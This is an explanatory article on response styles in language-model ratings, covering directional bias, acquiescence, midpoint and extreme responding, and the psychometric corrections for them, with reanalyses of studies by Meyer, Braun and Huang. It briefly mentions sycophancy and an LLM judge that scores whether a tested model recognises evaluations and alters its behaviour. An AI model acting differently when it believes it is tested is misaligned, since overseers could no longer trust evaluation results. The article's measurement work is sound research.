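# Response styles in language model ratings and what psychometric corrections can fix

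## What is a response style, and how could a language model have one?

A response style is a tendency to prefer certain answer categories on a rating scale regardless of what the item says. Someone with one may agree with nearly every statement, mostly choose the middle of the scale, or mostly choose its ends. Survey researchers have argued about response styles since at least the 1960s, because a questionnaire score affected by them partly measures how a person fills in questionnaires.

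Language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use rating scales too. Researchers give them personality and value questionnaires to fill in about themselves, and developers have them grade essays, conversations and the output of other models. The resulting scores may partly reflect how the model uses the scale. Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has tools for separating this effect from what is being rated. Researchers developed these tools on human data. A single answer is enough to show why they are needed.

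### One answer, several causes

Suppose a respondent reads "I worry about things" and picks 4 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral and 4 means "agree". The item measures neuroticism, a proneness to anxiety and low mood, and the natural reading is that the respondent worries a fair amount. But a respondent who agrees with most statements would also pick 4, as would one who favors the number 4 or its position in the row. A severe worrier whose honest answer is 5 might pick 4 to make a better impression. Some answers are just noise, and the same respondent would pick 3 on another day.

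A second item narrows this down if agreeing with it indicates the opposite. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) pairs "I worry about things" with "I keep my cool". The first item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, and the second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of it. Test writers can reverse an item by negating it or by using an antonym. Lozano, García-Cueto and colleagues illustrate both with "I consider myself a good person", which becomes "I do not consider myself a good person" or "I consider myself a bad person".

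Meyer and colleagues put the logic into one line:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $k_j$ is the keying (+1 for forward, −1 for reverse) and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The term $b_i$ is directional response bias, a pull toward one end of the scale, or toward one labelled option, regardless of content. The keying sign multiplies the trait but not the bias, so the trait moves answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Half the difference between the forward and reverse means, plus the midpoint, estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias.

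Five invented respondents show what this catches and what it misses:

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate worrier, no habit | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average worrier who agrees readily | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Severe worrier who shades both answers | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate worrier who keeps to the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
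| Moderate worrier who goes to the ends | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The pair of items exposes only ready agreement. Shading answers to make a good impression (socially desirable responding) depends on content, so it ends up in the trait estimate. Favoring the middle or the ends of the scale also distorts the trait estimate but leaves the bias estimate at zero. A preference for the number 4 would produce the same 4 and 4 as ready agreement. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to reverse the labels so that 1 means "strongly agree". Someone who readily agrees would then answer 2, while someone who prefers the number 4 would still answer 4.

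### Counting the habits

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The usual index is the mean answer to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, with the two kinds weighted equally and no answers reverse-scored. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, computes this index on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ready agreer in the table scores 0.75, and the moderate worrier without a habit scores 0.5. The audit then measures each model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations.

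Before averaging the answers to a personality test, testers normally recode the reverse-keyed ones (a 2 becomes a 4). They have to calculate the index before this step, because afterwards the bias raises the score on half the items and lowers it on the other half, and so cancels. Testers want this cancellation in a trait score, and it is the main argument for balanced questionnaires. If all the items are forward-keyed, nothing cancels, and someone who agrees readily gets the same neuroticism score as someone who really worries. Kieruj and Moors (2013) argue in *Response style behavior* that researchers can be sure respondents are agreeing regardless of content only when those respondents agree with opposite statements about the same attitude.

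Extreme responding is overuse of the end categories, measured by the share of answers at either endpoint. Midpoint responding is overuse of the middle category, measured by the share of answers there. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* notes that midpoint responding exists only on scales with an odd number of options. A respondent who answers mostly 2 and 4 on a five-point scale scores low on both measures. Some statistical models treat the two styles as opposite ends of one dimension, while others give each its own dimension. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* examines this choice by simulation.

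These two shares are cruder than the acquiescence index, because people with strong convictions also use the ends of the scale. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, a 2013 review, warn that counting answers this way works only across items on unrelated topics, where no single conviction can explain the pattern. The alternative is to compare the shares with those of a group that answered the same items. In the human sample behind *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), another audit of models as survey respondents, 27% of answers were at an endpoint, and a model's share can be interpreted only by comparison with a figure like that.

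A habit of choosing the midpoint can also look like an opinion. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how closely models' survey answers match those of European social groups, and includes an artificial respondent that always picks the exact centre. If this respondent, which has no opinions, still matches some groups better than others, those groups must use the scale more moderately.

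### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is. For a questionnaire, researchers usually estimate it from how strongly the items correlate with one another, most often using Cronbach's alpha. Validity is whether the score measures what its makers say it measures. A response style can raise estimated reliability while lowering validity. If respondents differ in how readily they agree, their answers to forward-keyed items will rise and fall together, and alpha will increase the more the questionnaire measures this tendency to agree.

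Each style distorts the data differently. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, acquiescence raises average scores and strengthens correlations between scales. Midpoint responding draws averages toward the centre, reduces the spread and also strengthens correlations, while extreme responding weakens correlations. They cite Baumgartner and Steenkamp's study of consumers' attitudes, in which health consciousness correlated with ethnocentrism at 0.28 for no obvious reason. After a correction for response styles, the correlation was 0.02. The more plausible correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness also fell, from 0.40 to 0.20.

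### How much it matters in people

Estimates of the size of these habits vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick's estimate of around 10% for the effect of acquiescence. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* cites studies in which the prevalence of response styles ranges from 11% to 60%, and in which they account for up to 43% of the variance.

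Meyer and colleagues derive a cleaner measure of directional bias from the correlation $\rho$ between respondents' forward and reverse means. This correlation would be −1 if people differed only in the trait, because those with high forward means would have low reverse means, and +1 if they differed only in bias. With enough items to make noise negligible, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents. Among 20,993 people who took a 300-item personality inventory, $\rho$ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 depending on the trait, which gives a bias share of 9% to 16%.

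Researchers disagree about how much response styles matter. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas call them "a serious threat" to research results and want researchers to do whatever they can to control for them. Others have long thought this concern exaggerated, including L. G. Rorer, who published "The great response-style myth" in 1965. The best-known recent argument for that view is *Mountain or Molehill?*, a 2016 simulation study by Hansjörg Plieninger. Plieninger generated artificial questionnaire data containing acquiescence and extreme responding, varied conditions such as the number of reverse-keyed items, and then analysed the data as an ordinary researcher would, ignoring the styles. Because he knew the true values, he could measure the damage to reliability, validity and scale scores. It was generally very small, especially for extreme responding, and for acquiescence when reverse-keyed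 items limited it. The exception was when the trait being measured correlated with the style. *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics* (Plieninger, 2018) summarises the result as a bias that grows with that correlation.

So it matters whether traits and styles correlate in real people. *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles* found that extreme and midpoint responding were mostly independent of personality, and that modelling extreme responding barely changed anyone's estimated trait level. But acquiescence was strongly related to several traits. Taken with Plieninger's result, this suggests there is little reason to worry about extreme and midpoint responding but more about acquiescence, at least on questionnaires without balanced keying. *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024) likewise found that acquiescence made unbalanced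 scales worse at predicting outside criteria.

Measures of acquiescence also correlate poorly with each other. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a comparison that counted agreement on a survey's own items and on a separate set of unrelated items, and the two counts hardly correlated. Kieruj and Moors gave balanced scales to 6,843 members of a household panel. They found extreme responding at all six scale lengths they tried (5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 points) but only weak evidence of acquiescence.

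Comparisons between groups with different response habits are riskier than comparisons within one population. In one study in the review, country characteristics explained about 63% of the variation between countries in acquiescence and 75% in extreme responding, while personal characteristics explained only 1% to 5% of the variation between individuals. A panel of language models from different developers is arguably more like a set of countries than a single population, so I would not rely on Plieninger's reassurance for such a panel without new evidence.

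### How a model could have one

A language model can have a response style whether or not it has a personality or a mind, because the definition requires neither. The model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and on a rating item those pieces include the digits 1 to 5. Anything that makes "4" more probable than the other digits, whatever the statement before it, is a response style. In the extreme case, a model gives every item the same rating, as five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested did on all 300 items of the inventory.

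Nobody has established what causes this bias. Meyer and colleagues doubt the obvious explanation, sycophancy (the tendency of trained assistants to go along with the user), because it should push every model toward agreement, while their models lean in both directions. Random noise does not explain the bias either, since a model's bias keeps its direction and size across similar questionnaires. It is less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries.

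Kieruj and Moors distinguish a response *set*, which is evoked by test conditions such as the format, from a response *style*, which comes from the respondent. Better test design can prevent a response set, but a response style calls for statistical correction. The models' bias looks like a mixture of the two.

### Respondents and judges

A model acting as a respondent rates itself. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, interviewed Claude Mythos Preview about its circumstances for the model's system card, the evaluation document that accompanies a release. *Model Welfare*, a third-party summary of a different Anthropic system card, describes how seven Claude versions rated their own sentiment on 18 topics, with most ratings between 3 and 5. Those ratings would be in the middle of a seven-point scale, which could reflect a habit of choosing the midpoint, but in the upper half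 of a five-point scale, which could reflect acquiescence or a wish to please.

An LLM judge is a language model that rates something other than itself. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the tested model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape what it does. Anthropic reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

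Each respondent habit corresponds roughly to a rater habit. Directional bias corresponds to severity, a rater's constant tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. (Studies differ on whether a positive number means harsh or lenient, so a severity figure needs to be reported with its sign convention.) If a judge were consistently one point harsher, every transcript now at 6 would drop below Anthropic's line, and the 43% would fall even though the model under test had not changed. If the same judge scored all four models equally harshly, their ranking might well stay the same. Midpoint responding corresponds to central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, and extreme responding corresponds to a rater's habit of using almost only the ends.

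Halo is the tendency to let one overall impression influence scores on separate criteria. It has no exact equivalent among respondents, though it resembles the way acquiescence makes unrelated scales correlate. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes a judge model that scores about 30 dimensions of behaviour. If the judge had a strong halo, those scores would provide far fewer than 30 separate pieces of evidence. This matters because in July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on this audit.

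The two roles need different remedies. Nobody can look up a respondent's true neuroticism, so the check has to come from the questionnaire itself, through keying. A judge scores objects that trusted people can also score, so its scores can be compared with theirs and analyzed with the rater models used in educational testing.

### What counts as one respondent

Survey statistics assume a population of separate respondents, which are easy to identify when they are people. Meyer and colleagues treat each model in its default state, without any assigned character, as one respondent, so two sizes of the same Llama model count as two. With respondents defined this way, directional bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models. A bias that all the models shared equally would not add to this figure, because it measures only how they differ from one another. Meyer and colleagues call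 it an open question what a model "individual" is.

Other researchers prompt one model with many personas and count each persona as a respondent. Much of the trait variation then comes from the prompts, while the habit of agreeing may come from the model and be the same in every persona. A constant habit shifts the mean ratings of forward and reverse items equally and doesn't change the correlation between them. A model that agrees far too much could therefore match humans on the correlation test, and only comparing its average level of agreement with a human sample's would reveal the problem.

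A researcher can also ask one model the same questions many times, with some randomness in how it generates answers. The spread of those answers reflects the randomness setting and largely disappears at zero, the setting Meyer and colleagues used. A hundred runs give a more precise estimate of one respondent's habit, but counting them as a hundred respondents would narrow the error bars without adding evidence about how models differ.

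## Do models agree or disagree with statements whatever they say?

People show acquiescence when a survey asks them to agree with one option instead of choosing between two. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), the first researchers to look for it in language models, copied this method in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*. They started from 176 opinion questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had put to the public. One asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The rewritten version begins "Wouldn't you agree that", mentions only the "more united" option and offers "yes" and "no" as answers. An acquiescent model should say "yes" more often than it chose "more united" in the original question.

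Nine models answered each version 50 times. All were from the Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 generation, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The study also tested four other survey effects, such as a preference for options at the top of a list, and no model followed the human pattern on all five. Misspelled and scrambled words, which don't change people's survey answers, significantly changed every model's answers. A shift after rewording is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be reacting to the changed text rather than to the invitation to agree. Compared with the base versions, the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta trained further on human ratings of their answers, tended to react less to rewording and more to spelling errors.

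### A lean toward "no"?

Another problem with the phrase "wouldn't you agree" is that a "no" can signal either agreement or disagreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Daniel Braun, adds plainer wordings and many more questions. Its 7,595 questions come from nine classification tasks on legal texts (seven in English, one in German and one in Polish), and each question has five wordings. Five models answered them: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

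In one of the English tasks, the model decides whether a contract clause caps a party's liability. The neutral wording offers the labels "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other four wordings are yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the clause specifies a cap, and the other three begin with "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree". Answering "yes" means choosing "Cap" in all of them except the "Do you disagree" version, where "no" means "Cap".

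Braun found fewer A answers in the reworded versions, although acquiescence should have produced more. In English, the plain yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. "Do you agree" had a similar effect and "Don't you agree" a smaller one. For "Do you disagree", Braun reports more "no" answers in four of the five models, and concludes that models lean toward the word "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

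That conclusion depends on the "disagree" wording, where Braun makes the wrong comparison. "No" means option A in that wording, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose option B in the neutral wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 1,390 against 479, an increase of 190%. The model chose A 2,915 times in the neutral wording, so the like-for-like comparison shows a fall of 52%. The table redoes the comparison for all five models, counting only answers that amount to option A.

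| Model | Neutral wording: option A | Plain yes/no: "yes" | "Do you disagree": "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 |

Each count is out of 3,394 English answers, so every model said "yes" more often than "no" in the "disagree" wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers equivalent to B rise from 479 in the neutral wording to 1,391 in the yes/no wording and 2,004 in the "disagree" wording. A tendency to answer "no" could explain the first increase but not the second, because each extra "no" to "Do you disagree" would have lowered the count.

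A simpler explanation is that the neutral wording produces too many A answers to begin with. Braun always listed option A first, and in five of the seven English tasks option B was just "Other" or "Other Statement". A model that prefers the first label, or a specific label to a vague one, will choose A too often, and then any new wording looks like a move toward B. (The first-place explanation needs an extra assumption. "Yes" also came first in the reworded questions, so the preference would have to be weaker for yes and no than for the original labels.)

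One small task isolates the effect of the labels. It has 84 clauses about soliciting customers, and its neutral and yes/no versions ask the same question word for word. The neutral version offers the answers "Restricted" and "Unrestricted", while the other offers "yes" and "no". All five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses. Offered "yes" and "no", they said "yes" for between 37 and 45 of them, and the correct number was 42. The large swing toward "no" therefore reflects the models becoming accurate rather than a bias toward "no".

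The other tasks have correct answers too. In total, option A was correct for 1,679 of the 3,394 English questions, according to the counts in the study's appendix. Every model chose it more often than that in the neutral wording. In the yes/no wording, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma still chose it too often, while the other three chose it too rarely. The liability task accounts for at least 72% of the increase in "no" in every model. On that task, GPT-4o answered "Cap" for 1,226 of 1,246 clauses and then "yes" for only 214, when 623 was correct. It said "no" too often, but it may have read the word "cap" narrowly, since the task also counts time limits on bringing a claim. On the largest English task, which is to spot definitions, three of the five models said "yes" more often than they had chosen "Definition".

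Braun's data show that changing the wording can alter hundreds or thousands of answers, which is a good reason to distrust any single yes/no question, but they don't show a general tendency to answer "no".

### The word, its position and its meaning

An ordinary yes/no question can't show whether a model favors the word "yes", its position or the verdict it expresses, because all three come with the same answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied them separately in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas with ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Some trials asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. "Yes" came first in half the trials and "no" in the other half, which separates a preference for the word from a preference for a position. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as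 A and B to isolate "verdict attachment", a preference for giving the affirmative verdict whatever the question proposes. Of the three components, this is the closest to acquiescence.

The makeup of the bias differs sharply between models. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the option printed last. Its verdict attachment was indistinguishable from zero. So at least one recent model has the habit that Braun described, and the habit is tied to a word. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question (−0.08), but it had the largest verdict attachment of any model, at +0.42. An auditor who only compared "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?" would have rated Luna among the best models and Sonnet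 4.5 as the worst.

Reasoning before answering reduced bias but didn't eliminate it. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total bias 0.70 closer to zero and cut Luna's verdict attachment to +0.22. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Huang tested had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero.

The size of the bias also depends on the question. When a model strongly favors one answer to a dilemma, it gives that answer in every wording, but wording can change the answer when the model is almost undecided. This is worrying for personality questionnaires, because a language model has very little basis for a firm answer to an item such as "I like to go to parties". A habit of agreeing or disagreeing could easily decide its response.

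Models vary similarly on logic questions, which have the advantage of a known right answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short inferences with words like "probably" and "might". In one, Savir is probably going to be at the party, and the model must say whether Savir might be there. A model's score is the lower of its accuracy on items where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on items where "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance. Most had a fixed preference for one answer, strongly "yes" in some and strongly "no" in others.

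### Separating trait from bias on a rating scale

Personality inventories use rating scales, and the good ones already contain the reversals that these experimenters had to build. Meyer and colleagues made use of this in June 2026, in the largest study of directional response bias in models so far. In their model, introduced above, the keying flips the sign of the trait $\theta_i$ but not of the bias $b_i$. Averaging over many items makes the noise negligible. With $m$ as the midpoint of the scale, respondent $i$'s mean answers to the forward items, $F_i$, and to the reverse items, $R_i$, are then

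$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad\qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

Solving for the trait and the bias gives the two estimates described earlier:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i - R_i) \qquad\qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i + R_i) - m$$

Suppose a model's mean answer on a five-point neuroticism scale is 3.8 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3.2, just above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.6, so the bias is 0.6 of a scale point toward agreement. If a researcher had used only the forward items, the score would have been 3.8, and the model would have seemed rather anxious. With only the reverse items, the score after the usual recoding would have been 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, and the model would have seemed calm. These two scores differ by 1.2, which is twice the bias.

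In an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured this gap, which they called "agree bias". They computed it for three models on a 50-item personality test that about a million people had taken online. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had 1.5. In the notation above, those are biases of 0.3 and 0.75 of a scale point. Because all three models leaned toward agreement, acquiescence seemed a reasonable description at the time.

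The formula for the share of variation due to bias, quoted earlier, follows from the same model. Suppose that trait and bias are independent, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The bias enters both means with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

while the variance of each mean is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation $\rho$ between forward and reverse means, and rearranging it gives the share:

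$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If trait and bias are correlated, the shares are no longer exact, but $\rho$ is still negative when the trait has the larger variance and positive when the bias does. Any noise left in the means pulls $\rho$ toward zero and both shares toward 50%, which makes people and models look more alike than they are.

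### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The inventory in question, the IPIP-NEO-300, measures the "Big Five" personality traits with 300 items, of which 40% to 60% are reverse-keyed, depending on the trait. Meyer and colleagues presented every item in a fresh conversation, with a system message telling the model to act as a respondent and to reply only with one of the valid answers. They compared 46 open-weight models and 10 proprietary ones with an archive of 20,993 people. These are the correlations between forward and reverse means:

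| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, but models with higher ratings for worrying also tended to have higher ratings for keeping cool. These correlations yield the bias shares given earlier, 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items lowers the models' share to about 78% to 87%.

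Fifty-six models is a small sample for estimating correlations. The 95% interval for agreeableness runs from +0.42 to +0.75, which corresponds to a bias share of 71% to 88%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the panel includes several sizes of the same model family, and these are not independent samples. Even the bottom of the interval is far above the human figure.

Among the open models, which have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and never statistically significant. With only 46 models, though, an observed correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to slightly above zero, so the data can't rule out a moderate decline in bias as models get larger.

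The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues think this comparison favors the models too much, because a person's bias estimate includes random noise that a model answering at temperature zero (always giving its most probable answer) doesn't have. They therefore also compare each model with the average human, and by that measure every group of models looks more biased than people. This second comparison arguably favors the models too little, because averaging over thousands of people removes noise but also cancels the biases of people who agree readily against those of people who disagree readily. The best proprietary models probably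 lie between the two results, which would put them fairly near ordinary people on some traits.

### Consistency that depends on the keying

Researchers often defend a model's personality scores by pointing to high reliability. The two-component model predicts when this reliability will be spurious. After recoding, a forward item equals $\theta + b$ plus noise and a reverse item equals $\theta - b$ plus noise. Two items with the same keying therefore share $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two items with opposite keying share only $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. On a long questionnaire in which a proportion $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the average pair shares

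$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

Bias counts fully as consistency when a questionnaire has no reversed items, and cancels out when half the items are reversed. In these models, bias makes up 85% of the variation. If their shared variance on an all-forward questionnaire is set at 1, it falls to 0.46 when a fifth of the items are reversed and to 0.15 when half are. For people, with a bias share of 13%, the figures are 0.92 and 0.87. People should therefore look almost equally consistent on any questionnaire, while models should look consistent only when few items are reversed.

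To check this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed. Some are self-report scales and others are behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries, where an item counts as reversed if the risky option carries the other label. Across all 29 measures, the higher the proportion of reversed items, the lower the average correlation between items (r = −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people). On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha turned negative in places, falling to −0.52 on one behavioural task. Alpha can be negative when bias dominates a short balanced scale, because more pairs of items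 have opposite keying than the same keying (25 against 20 on a ten-item scale).

The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The conditions varied whether the model saw its earlier answers, whether the researchers took its answers from its text or its probabilities, and the order of the answer options. The pattern was about as strong in models above 7.5 billion parameters as in those below.

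Misread negations could also explain the apparent bias, since many reverse-keyed items contain a negation and language models handle negation unreliably. A model that overlooks the "not" will agree with both versions of a statement. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the personality analysis using only the reverse-keyed items without a negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negations can't be the main cause.

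### Profiles that change with the items

If bias determines most of a score, the choice of items largely determines the profile. Meyer and colleagues showed this by scoring every model twice on 14 measures, once from the forward items and once from the reverse items. The two profiles nearly coincide for the average human but differ for the models, much more on the risk measures than on personality. On an index of this instability, the average human scored 0.09, the proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones averaged 0.48. Even the profiles of leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 shifted substantially.

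A model with a bias toward agreement would score high on everything in an all-forward battery. It would appear more neurotic, more extraverted, more agreeable and more fond of risk than the same model in an all-reverse battery. Someone who wanted to show that a model is reckless, or that it is prudent, could do either by choosing items, without altering a single answer. Nor does it help to replace questionnaires with behavioural tasks, as researchers who distrust self-reports often suggest. The tasks in this battery were more sensitive to the bias than the questionnaires. (One of them, a set of choices between described gambles, mixes up the position of the options with whether the gamble is about gains or losses, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.)

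### Why a pull in both directions is not acquiescence

The bias estimates that Meyer and colleagues obtained lie on both sides of zero. Some models agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and others reject both. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, can't explain the models that reject both. It would produce estimates that vary in size but lie mostly above zero. A wish to look good doesn't explain the results either, because its effect ends up in the trait estimate rather than the bias estimate.

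Particular models may still acquiesce. A positive bias could be a pull toward agreement or toward high numbers, and reversing the labels would separate the two. The pattern across the 29 measures holds when the options are reversed, but this doesn't settle the question because the pattern depends only on the size of the biases, not their direction. The test is whether each model's bias keeps its sign after the reversal.

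The results on yes/no questions make a single cause look even less likely. Sonnet 4.5 favors a particular word, Luna favors the affirmative verdict, and the models that Hasan and colleagues tested show bias in both directions on plain logic questions. "Directional response bias" is therefore the safer term, and "acquiescence" is better reserved for cases where a researcher has shown that the bias is toward agreement itself.

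### How much a bias share of 81% to 90% proves

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent psychological profiles of language models are largely artifacts of measurement. The evidence for this is strong for profiles based on unbalanced questionnaires. The bias share alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a ratio that can be high when its numerator is large or when the rest of its denominator is small.

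If every developer trained its assistant to be genuinely and equally agreeable, the trait variance between models would be zero and the bias share would be 100%, even if the biases were tiny. A smaller reduction in trait variance also raises the bias share. In the human figures, the trait accounts for 87% of the variation and bias for 13%. If the trait's standard deviation shrank to about a sixth of its human size and the bias stayed the same, the bias share would rise to 85%.

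The per-model estimates suggest that many models, especially open ones, have larger biases than people do and also differ less from one another in the trait. They cluster near the middle of the scale on all five traits. This counts against the idea that the models share a genuine personality, since equally agreeable assistants would cluster well above the middle on agreeableness. Models would be expected to cluster near the middle if the content of the items had little influence on their answers. The formula also gives a middle score to a model that answers every item the same way.

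The 46 open models have at most 70 billion parameters, and the five models that never varied their answers include two with only about a billion. Meyer and colleagues consider the ten proprietary models too few to support separate conclusions. Among those ten, the correlation between forward and reverse means was weaker than in the open models, though still well outside the negative range typical of people. The 81% to 90% figure therefore describes a mixed set of mostly small models, some of which date from 2024. It is not an estimate of how much of Claude's or GPT's score is due to bias, partly because it is a share of the variation between models, which can't be applied to a single model's score. It also applies only to models in their default state, not to models answering as an assigned person, as in *Probable but Not Valid*.

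There is also direct evidence that models differ in ways that depend on content. Huang had models rate both courses of action in each dilemma on numerical scales, in 24 forms, and subtracted one rating from the other. Like the half-difference above, this cancels a constant pull toward high or low numbers. The resulting ranking of dilemmas was stable across forms, including the unusual ranking of one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

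*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reached a similar result at a much larger scale. It partly counters the study of 56 models, though Wulff is an author of both. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is, for a total of about 75 million ratings. The analysis splits each rating into a part that all the models share for that word, a constant offset for the model, a part specific to that model and that word, and noise. The specific part accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests one gender. This part was also coherent, in that a model's deviations on one property were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models.

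So models have individual leanings that a constant bias can't produce. But these leanings concern particular words, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether they predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Some of the 16.9% may also reflect how models use the scale, because the constant offset captures only a uniform shift up or down. If one model spreads its ratings over the whole scale and another keeps close to the middle, the first will rate pleasant words higher and unpleasant words lower than the second, and the analysis will count this difference as individuality.

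## Do models answering surveys avoid the ends of the scale?

How widely a model spreads its ratings is separate from which way it leans. Most evidence on spread comes from models used as synthetic respondents, where a researcher describes a person in the prompt and asks the model to answer a survey as that person would. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, published in August 2026, Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers with the employees' own.

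The 263 employees had answered 68 items in spring 2020 about their work performance, work engagement and attitudes to organisational change. Each model answered as 100 of these employees. For each one, it received profile fields such as age, education, role, sector and how relevant recent changes were to the person, but none of the person's answers.

| | People | Average of 37 models | Range across models |
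|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at an endpoint | 27% | 5% | 0% to 15% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | 38% | 26% to 50% |
| Spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation, scale points) | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.66 to 1.03 |

All 37 models differ from people in the same direction on all three measures, but the direction varies on acquiescence. The average shift toward agreement is small, at 0.24 human standard deviations, and individual models range from −0.54 (Claude Sonnet 5) to +1.26 (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). Eight models agree less than people do, including all six Claude models in the study.

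These figures probably understate how much models would compress their ratings under an ordinary prompt. The prompt used here told models to use the full range of the scale, because several models mostly answered 3 in pilot runs without that instruction.

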